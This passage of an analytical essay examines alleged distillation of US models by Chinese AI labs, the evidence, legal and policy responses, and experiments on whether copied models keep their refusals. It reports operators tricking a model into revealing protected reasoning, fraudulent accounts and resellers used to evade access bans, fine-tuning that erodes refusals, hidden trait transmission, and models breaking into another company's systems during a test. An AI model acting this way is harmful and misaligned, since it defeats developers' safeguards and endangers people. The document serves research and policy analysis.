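Some of the traffic may not have become training data. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI states that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. An engineer in Shanghai who wants help with a bug has to break the same access rules as one collecting training data. Anthropic says the resale networks mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which makes the two harder to separate. Its counts cover only the campaigns it detected against Claude, so they understate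 total copying from US models, though they may overstate how much Claude text was used to train student models.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are the largest figure and the hardest to interpret. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, they come to trillions of tokens, closer to the amount used for pre-training than for fine-tuning. Either the exchanges were much shorter than he assumed or Alibaba was doing more than collecting examples to imitate.

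It could have been using Claude as a grader. Lambert had dismissed this possibility in July as too expensive, since a big reinforcement learning run involves tens of millions of attempts. Two months later, Anthropic reported that one company had obtained 151 million exchanges in three months. That weakens the argument that nobody could get enough access, but grading one long attempt may take many exchanges, and Anthropic's total does not show how many exchanges were for grading.

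Much of the text may also not have depended on Claude's special strengths. Lambert says most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has. Many models can do that work. He argues that an API gives a company that has money but can't buy enough chips more compute, because the teacher's owner supplies the hardware. The Center for a New American Security also says that distillation frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other uses. An adequate open-weight model running on rented chips could provide much of this benefit.

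### The advisory of September 2026

The US government made a much stronger claim about what the copying contributed. In the joint advisory, published on 8 September according to MeriTalk, the agencies said that distillation was the core of AI development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and "not merely a supplement" to it. The agencies also said that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

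The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak support, because a company can run a large, sophisticated operation to obtain something useful but secondary. The claim is also hard to reconcile with R1-Zero's high mathematics score, which it reached without copied examples. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish. They also say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. Such an omission can make the figure misleading, but without an estimate of the missing cost, the objection does not show how much DeepSeek relied on copying.

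The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list, so DeepSeek could have used only some of the GPT-4 models to train the original versions. The agencies may have meant the updated models that DeepSeek released under the same names later in 2025. Either the period or the list must still be wrong, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September.

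The list for Moonshot also has some odd entries. It includes GPT-3, a 2020 model from which a leading developer in 2025 would have learned little. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so learning from it required no false account and took nothing restricted.

These errors matter to anyone using the advisory to argue that a particular teacher model produced a particular student model, but they don't show that the campaigns were invented. Anthropic had described several of them months earlier, and the advisory adds details about others, such as StepFun's use of Claude and GPT models to improve coding in its Step 4 model. The abilities listed for DeepSeek include legal tasks, question answering and creative writing as well as agentic functions, which suggests that the developer was trying to improve a general commercial product.

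### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument over how much distillation contributed became most heated over Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot launched in mid-July 2026. According to The Information, K3 topped an Arena coding leaderboard based on users' preferences, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Moonshot ranked K3 behind both overall.

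Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. He described a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of US models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. In September, the joint advisory also said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

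The main objection was that Moonshot had too little time. Randy Xia, a member of its team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, also thought it almost impossible to train so strong a model on Fable 5 that quickly (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lambert likewise considers an effect unlikely given the timing.

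Xia's dates omit an earlier period of access to Fable 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic restricted access on 12 June, so at least some people could use the model before then. The gap before K3's launch was therefore more than a month, though access was restricted for part of it. Moonshot could have finished pre-training K3 months earlier and added some Fable examples during post-training. A month is enough time to do that, but very little time to work out which examples help and then run large-scale reinforcement learning on the result.

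Moonshot plausibly trained K3 on some Fable data, but it is not plausible that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. Kratsios and the agencies asserted the first claim and encouraged readers to believe the second. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*. He judges that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's ability but accounts for nowhere near all of it.

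Mowshowitz notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If Fable had given K3 an exceptional boost, the score would probably be above the trend. But earlier distillation may already have raised the trend, in which case the score shows only that Fable added nothing unusual.

K3's lead on one leaderboard is weaker evidence. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from US ones, but the lead doesn't rule out distillation, because a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert gives the example of a version of Claude Sonnet that outperformed the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to how well Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from Opus.

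Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, but this doesn't prove much either. In *Open models recap*, a podcast by Lambert and Brand, Florian Brand of Prime Intellect explains that models pick up their manners and sense of identity during supervised fine-tuning, while the strong abilities come later, from reinforcement learning. A model that calls itself Claude was probably trained on some text from Claude, but the name doesn't show how much it learned from that text.

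The public evidence for the accusation is thin, and several researchers complained about this in July, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic later provided some support in the overview of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which mentions that one distillation case between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Fable or the related Mythos models. This makes it more likely that someone distilled Fable, but Anthropic does not name the company there or say what it trained.

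### What the accused have said

The companies have mostly not responded to the accusations. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and Moonshot did not answer The Next Web in July. Xia's joke is the closest thing to a rebuttal from inside one of the companies, but it disputes only the timing, not whether Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs.

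Chinese officials have been more direct. In an April memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, and the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. After the K3 accusation, China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that everyone uses. If everyone uses it, Chinese developers presumably do too, and the disagreements are over whether they had permission and how much distillation helped.

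### Why outsiders cannot measure the contribution

Outsiders cannot train K3 with and without the Fable data and compare the results. They lack the base model, the training data and the distilled text, and the Center for a New American Security points out that records of that text are spread across several US companies. Epoch AI also projects that such training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

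Only Moonshot could run the comparison, perhaps on a smaller version of K3. Brand doubts that any lab will publish such a study, because the lab would have to reveal how it got the teacher's reasoning traces.

Even a good experiment might soon be out of date. The Center for a New American Security points out that using a US model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a different effect from grading ones that take 10 million. As a partial remedy, it recommends small experiments with public teacher models, which can show that a method works and roughly how the gain changes with scale, but not what a particular company did.

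Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation contributed either. Chinese models come closer to US ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This might be because coding and science are easier to distil, or equally because Chinese developers concentrate on abilities that customers pay for. The Center for a New American Security acknowledges that either would produce this pattern.

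The overall gap between the countries is just as ambiguous. The US lead on the Epoch index, as read by SCSP, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although the agencies say that organised distillation was under way throughout that year. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158. Distillation was evidently not enough to keep the gap closing during 2025, but the gap might have grown faster without it.

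The distillers' behaviour suggests that distillation helps them but does not show how much. The Center for a New American Security argues that capable, well-funded firms in a cutthroat market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they put so much into distillation and it were not worthwhile. That is reasonable, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model also suggests that it valued the newest teacher. But companies will keep doing something cheap even if the gain is small, and Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little. Persistence shows that the companies expect the benefit to exceed the cost, and the agencies report that these companies keep the cost down by sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

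The Center for a New American Security also cites remarks by Chinese researchers. Wang Xiang of Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which the Center takes to mean distillation. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. These remarks are evidence that the practice is common and that at least one informed observer worries about dependence on it.

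Its remaining argument is that China has few companies selling expert data and training tasks, so developers may be getting these from US models instead. Lambert and Brand, who visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, were also surprised by how little outside data the developers seemed to use. By July they were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of laboratories wanting to buy from them, though Brand cautioned against relying too heavily on the laboratories' accounts. If that market grows, Chinese developers will have another source for some of what they now get by distillation.

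Lambert estimates that copying gains a company a few months in a specific domain where a US model is far ahead. This is an experienced developer's judgement, not a measurement. He and Brand add that if distillation explained the success of the best open models, others could easily catch up by distilling those models, and nobody has managed this. The argument is suggestive, but many of them also lack the compute to train a model of K3's size.

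## The commercial harm and what the law protects

A developer can lose money to a competitor that distills its model, even if nobody uses the copy to hurt anyone. Training a frontier model costs a great deal and producing one more answer costs little, so the price of each answer also has to cover a share of the research. A competitor that copies part of that research has less research cost to recover and can charge less.

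### How copying undercuts the original

Suppose a company spends F on research and training, sells Q batches of a million tokens each, and pays c to generate each batch. It breaks even when:

price per batch = c + F / Q

In a hypothetical example, the leader spends $1 billion on research, sells 500 million batches and pays $1 to generate each one, so it has to charge $3 to cover its costs. A follower that reaches similar ability for $250 million can charge $1.50 at the same volume. If the follower then publishes the weights, other companies can run the model without having paid for any research, and competition between them pushes the price toward $1. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that US developers in effect subsidise the world's AI market. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, add that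 the advantage can compound, because a follower that copies a good coding agent can use it to build its next model.

Real figures are easier to find for leading AI companies' costs than for their losses. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development from 2024 to early 2026. That figure covers all research and development computing at both companies, and a distiller gets only part of the benefit.

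The copied text is cheap by comparison. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 410 billion tokens at the top of Lambert's range for Moonshot and MiniMax would cost about $4 million, and less through shared subscriptions. The distiller still has to pay for chips, staff and the rest of the training.

Lost sales are much harder to estimate, and neither IAPS nor Just Security estimates them. The right comparison is with the competitor that would have existed without distillation, which might have been somewhat worse or a few months later but would probably still have been cheap. A joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that US companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best US ones. The report examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding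 tool. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The committees also found that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. So part of the price gap would remain even if all copying stopped.

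Distillers are also paying customers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 it had given up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens by refusing their traffic. At the same assumed price, each trillion tokens would bring in $10 million, a substantial sum but tiny compared with the cost of research.

Customers also gain from a lower price. Suppose a customer switches from the $3 model to the $1.50 one and gets equally good answers. For each batch, the leader loses $3 of income but saves the $1 it would have spent generating the text, so it is $2 worse off. The customer saves $1.50, and the follower makes $0.50 after spending $1 to generate the batch. The leader's loss equals the other two's combined gains, so the public as a whole loses mainly if developers respond by doing less research. A sponsor of an October 2026 bill on distillation made this argument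 to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that copying rewards stealing over innovation. Distillation does give developers a reason to cut research, but neither Just Security nor Wildeford and Bearman name a developer that has done so.

### Four legal claims

In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the think tank CSIS urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms, according to Just Security. Without such a law, a developer has to rely on older laws written for other kinds of copying.

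Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. A customer who agreed not to build a competing model and then built one has broken the agreement. But a contract binds only those who accepted it. A laboratory that bought access from a reseller may never have accepted the terms, and someone who downloads the resulting open-weight model hasn't. The developer would also have to prove its losses and then enforce the judgment against a company in China.

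In practice, the usual remedy is to close the account, and until recently even that was rare. In Interconnects, Lambert recalls only one prominent case of a developer restricting a company's accounts before the recent action against Chinese laboratories. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the resellers, since courts may have jurisdiction over some of them and their business depends on low legal risk.

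Of the available legal protections, copyright is the least suited to distillation. A US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author, so a developer cannot easily claim copyright in text that its model wrote. Any human creativity in an answer is more likely to come from the customer who wrote the prompt, and the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have given customers whatever rights the companies hold in the output. Copyright also protects the wording of a text but not the skill behind it, and a student model can learn a skill such as checking its arithmetic without reproducing any of its teacher's sentences.

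Trade secret law protects know-how that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner has a claim only if the other side obtained it by improper means. US federal law counts misrepresentation as improper, but not reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made.

An ordinary answer is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret because the developer sells it to anyone who pays. A hidden reasoning trace is a better candidate because the developer withholds it. IAPS suggests that a model's capabilities, taken together, might also qualify, though it acknowledges that this would be a novel interpretation. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers a partial precedent. In that case, a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could amount to taking the database behind them,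 even though anyone could look up a single quote.

The developer would then have to prove that the copied text gave the competing product its abilities. A Chinese analysis, 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), describes this as a serious obstacle. A court could order the defendant to hand over its training records. Those records would settle much of the dispute about models like K3, but the defendant would need a reason to obey the order.

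The last claim is computer misuse under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain. A customer with a genuine account who trains a competing model on the answers has therefore probably not broken the Act. A company that uses false identities to get around a regional ban is in a weaker position, and according to Just Security, the Act may fit such conduct more directly than trade secret law does.

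Tricking a model into revealing its reasoning falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning without breaking encryption or compromising a database. A prosecutor would have to argue that the reasoning was off limits even though OpenAI's own system produced it for them. Just Security also notes that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any of these laws.

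The law thus protects a developer more against deception than against others learning from its model's answers. Lambert makes roughly the same distinction.

### How the US government has classed distillation

The US government has treated distillation mainly as a matter of national security, which gives it tools that a private company lacks. In NSTM-4, a memorandum dated 23 April 2026 and signed by Kratsios, the White House promised to share information with US companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

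NSTM-4 concedes that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Defense One (2026). According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the memorandum objects that these models achieve comparable results on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that distillers can remove security protections.

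If a distilled copy performs slightly worse than the original, the commercial harm is limited, because customers with the hardest tasks have a reason to keep paying for the original. Some harm remains, since the copy is cheaper and may be good enough for answering customers or taking inventory. The copy may also lack some of the original's dangerous abilities.

In a follow-up memo, also titled *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS notes that NSTM-4 accepts ordinary distillation as legitimate, including its use in open-weight models. IAPS also criticises NSTM-4 for ignoring distillers' access to advanced chips and for not specifying which legal powers the government would use against them. GovExec (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June again listed distillation as a concern and directed defence and intelligence officials to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced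 models.

Congress has a more specific proposal. The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is to stop foreign adversaries from threatening national security by extracting "key technical features" of closed US models. The bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department identifies the foreign entities that have carried out "model extraction attacks" and those that supply fraudulent accounts.
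2. The government publishes a list of the attackers.
3. A committee of officials votes on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.
4. The President may freeze their property under emergency economic powers, but does not have to.

According to Just Security, the first stage is a chance to find out how much each laboratory depends on distillation. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

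The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security said in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

Critics say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) points out that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could in effect widen a federal offence by editing its terms. The article recommends defining the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, publishing a summary of the evidence for every accusation, and protecting open-source development and safety research. The first change would bring the bill closer to the conduct that the law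 already treats as wrong.

The government could act without the new law. To put a company on the Entity List, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. US suppliers then need a licence to sell it controlled goods, which officials can refuse by default. Just Security recommends first listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then sanctioning the individuals and resellers involved, and freezing the laboratories' property only if they continue. It warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

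IAPS also proposes using a 2022 law on the theft of US intellectual property, which requires the President to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on those responsible. That law applies only to trade secrets, so IAPS wants Congress to amend it so that extraction attacks count as trade secret theft. No court has ruled on whether they do, but the amendment would settle the question for the purpose of sanctions.

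*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to step in.

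### Whose interests the security language serves

Lambert fears that the security language will lead to rules that bind Americans more than the Chinese laboratories. He expects the laboratories to keep distilling regardless of US law, much as Chinese video and image developers have taken risks with copyrighted material that US companies would not. American users of the resulting models, however, would have to comply. He doubts that Congress would ban open models outright, but fears that legal uncertainty and paperwork could have much the same effect on small developers. He estimates that replacing the Chinese models would take at least six months, and that by then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

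According to Zhou, a provision in the Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers, as well as any model "substantially derived" from theirs by methods that include distillation. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. If those Chinese models came from the listed developers, a literal reading of the provision could bar the department from using Nemotron, even though Nvidia is an American company.

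Critics also say that the leading developers are in no position to complain. They trained their models on text from the internet, often against the wishes of the people who wrote it. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

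Just Security replies that the two kinds of copying differ. The distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and work in a country where commercial AI can reach the military. Authors can sue US developers in US courts, but those developers have little hope of a remedy in China. Most importantly, the government has its own interest in keeping dangerous abilities out of hostile hands, whatever the developers did.

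This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but only by setting aside the commercial complaint. If the case for government action rests on military use, then lost revenue does not justify sanctions, and the government has to show that distillation gives an adversary something dangerous.

The developers also put safety first in their public statements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) leads with the company's earlier warning about missing safeguards and names Zhipu as a company that distilled the cyber capabilities of US models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents distillation as a safety issue with implications for national security.

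Anthropic has turned away paying customers to prevent distillation. This shows that it takes the problem seriously, but a company interested only in profit might do the same, because the lost fees are small compared with the future sales it would be protecting. Whatever a developer's motives, its claims about safety can be true even when it stands to gain from them.

### Does protecting the lead make AI safer?

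Some advocates argue that the commercial harm is itself a safety problem. Hansen says that a longer US lead over China would give developers more time to develop models safely. For example, if Chinese models were eight months behind with distillation and would be eleven months behind without it, preventing distillation would give US developers three more months for testing without letting China overtake them.

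US developers might not have used those months for testing, though, because they also compete with one another. A company one month ahead of its nearest American competitor cannot pause for three months without risking its lead, however far behind China is. Unless the US companies slow down together, the extra lead over China may just let them keep racing each other. Being ahead of China also did not prevent the incident Hansen opens with, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another US company, Hugging Face, during a security test in July 2026. Extra revenue would not necessarily improve safety either, because a company can spend it on safety research or on a bigger training run.

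Wildeford and Bearman describe a more convincing link. Several developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. A capable Chinese model with weak safeguards raises that existing danger, so a US developer can argue that its own release adds little. For example, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Distillation could therefore lower standards at companies that never copied anything. But the argument justifies weaker safeguards only if the Chinese model really has the dangerous ability, and the concession in NSTM-4 is a reason to test for that ability first.

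The size of the lead to be protected is also uncertain. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Z.AI had missed a November release date for its next flagship model, partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This suggests that losing access delayed at least one laboratory.

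Kevin Xu, an investor who has visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, argues in Interconnected that the delay would be temporary. He sees distillation as a shortcut for laboratories short of good data, and thinks China could build a data industry far more easily than it could build advanced chipmaking machines. He also expected the big technology companies to need distillation less because they have their own data, but Anthropic has since accused one of them, Alibaba, of the largest distillation campaign. Xu suggests that letting some copying continue might keep competitors dependent on it. This is plausible, but it assumes that a laboratory cannot copy and learn to do its own research at the same time.

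### Does wider access make AI safer?

The opposite argument is that cheap, capable open models are good for safety because researchers outside the big companies can examine their weights, retrain them and test ways of making them safer, which they can't do through an API. If distillation makes open models more like frontier ones, what researchers learn from them is also more likely to apply to frontier models. Competition also lowers prices and leaves less power with a few companies.

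These are good arguments for open models but weaker ones for unauthorised distillation. Researchers need a capable model with public weights, but it need not come from a laboratory that used false accounts. Lambert notes that the best open models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so open developers need Claude or GPT less. Zhou reports that a US company, Reflection AI, released its first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters, in October 2026.

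For now, though, the House committees think the US has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes US companies as choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and "cheap, capable China-based alternatives". A crackdown that removed the Chinese models before good replacements existed would therefore harm research.

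The benefit to competition may not last either. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies can generally keep using weights they have already downloaded under the old terms, but the next version may not be as cheap or as open.

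## Which safeguards and flaws the copy inherits

Distillation might pass a model's trained refusals to the student, but it doesn't transfer the model's external safeguards. Whoever runs the student has to build new ones or go without.

The owner's output filter can still affect the student indirectly, because it limits what the distiller can collect. If the filter blocks instructions for making a toxin, the student can't learn them from that answer. If the owner's system sends a standard refusal in their place and the distiller keeps it as training data, the student gets one example of refusing.

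The teacher model's trained refusals are ordinary text, so a student can learn to imitate them. The student may also already refuse some requests if its owner started from a model with safety training, and the owner can train it to refuse more later. Experiments on copied refusals reach different results largely because they differ on these points.

### Experiments on refusals

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to the medical model Meditron-7B through an interface that returned only text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, which took 16 hours on one chip and cost about $12. The training data contained answers to ordinary medical questions and no examples of refusals.

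Jahan and Sun tested the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama on 50 harmful prompts, covering subjects such as forged prescriptions and self-harm. They also used 5,000 harmful prompts that another model generated. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer was safe.

| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 prompts | Prompts not refused, of 50 | Unsafe answers to 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
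| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 33 | 7 | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 23 | 39 | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, distilled (student) | 43 | 47 | 65.3% |

The student was less safe than both its teacher and the model it started from. The gap was smaller in the larger test but in the same direction. The smaller test had only 50 prompts, though, and the teacher, Meditron, was a poor example of safety, with unsafe answers to two-thirds of them. Meditron's two scores are also hard to reconcile. If it gave a real answer to only 7 prompts, at least 26 of its 33 "unsafe" answers must have been refusals or evasions that the classifier marked as unsafe.

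The experiment also leaves unclear how much medical skill the student gained. Jahan and Sun measured how closely its answers resembled the teacher's, not whether they were medically correct. On one measure, the untuned Llama was closer to the teacher (0.50) than the student was (0.42), and on another the student was slightly closer (0.35 against 0.32). So the experiment is weaker evidence that the student became a capable medical model than that it became less safe.

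Jahan and Sun did not train a comparison model on medical answers from some other source, so the damage might have come from fine-tuning on any narrow set of harmless text. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, did make such a comparison. They took three small models that already had safety training and distilled each from a larger model of the same family, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They also fine-tuned the same students on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student complied with, on the benchmark where distillation did it the most damage:

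| Student and benchmark | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Distillation on harmless tasks weakened the refusals of all three students. Training without a teacher weakened them about as much in Gemma and Qwen, so copying from another model was not the main cause there. Only Llama's refusals weakened clearly more with distillation than without a teacher. None of the students stopped refusing altogether, and on AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, all three complied less than 6% of the time. The experiment used the teachers' full probabilities, which an ordinary API does not return.

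Compliance depended heavily on the format of the training text. The figures above come from training in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues trained on the same content without the markers, Gemma's compliance rose only to 19.2% and Qwen's stayed at 17.8%, while Llama's still rose to 29.8%.

Earlier research found that the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt shift in a consistent direction when the prompt is harmful, and that this "refusal direction" helps trigger a refusal. Gemma's refusal direction had a similarity to the original of 0.53 after distillation in chat format and 0.99 after distillation on plain text, where 1 means unchanged. Training at length on answers to harmless chat requests seems to weaken the signal that helps trigger refusals. Someone copying a chatbot would normally train in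 chat format, so the chat-format figures are probably the relevant ones.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied how a model weighs harm against its goals. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B from 22 short scenarios, one version more willing to accept harm to people and one less willing. Both then answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers. This text contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They used it to train students built on other base models, and tested those students on ManagerBench, in which a model has to choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm, in per cent:

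| Model | Harm-accepting version | Original version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The students moved towards their teacher's disposition, even though they were trained only on correct answers to science questions. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and the Granite students trained on its three versions barely differed.

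On benchmarks of openly harmful requests, Tang and Yen found no consistent pattern, but the teachers themselves hardly differed on these requests. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. The experiment shows that a disposition can pass through ordinary answers, but it could not show whether a weakened tendency to refuse would pass the same way.

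### What decides whether a copy refuses

These results are consistent if we distinguish refusing an openly harmful request from weighing harm in an ordinary decision. A student learns to refuse mainly from examples of refusals, and a distiller who wants useful answers collects few of those. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared two sets of answers to 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's training data. Only 210 prompts had a refusal in either set. A company asking for code would probably get even fewer refusals and would have good reason to discard them.

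Developers can use distillation to teach refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests. The student then wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's scores. It picked up the safer behaviour without the habit of refusing harmless requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when students were trained on teachers' written reasoning about safety, their safety varied with the teacher, but a bigger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

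The copy's safeguards also depend on the starting model. A base model that a company trains itself has had no safety training, so there are no refusals for distillation to remove. If the company starts from a finished chat model, as Budathoki and colleagues did, further training can weaken the model's existing refusals.

The owner can also add safety training afterwards. Tang and Yen applied preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one, to students of the harm-accepting teacher. The Qwen student's compliance with HarmBench requests fell from 20.5% to 4.0%, and the Granite student's from 7.0% to 0.5%. But the inherited disposition remained. After the same training, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of the ManagerBench scenarios, compared with 52.1% for the student of the original teacher.

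When Tang and Yen instead did the safety training by fine-tuning the students on example answers to safety-related prompts, compliance with harmful requests jumped to 60% or more. An owner who adds safety training therefore still has to check that it worked.

Anthropic's warning that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is therefore reasonable for a distiller who collects only useful answers and does no safety training afterward. But such a model lacks refusals because its owner did not train it to refuse, and a model that reached the same ability without copying would also lack them if its owner skipped that training.

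### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Tang and Yen's student models learned an attitude to harm from text that never mentioned harm. The best-known example of this is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published the full study in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

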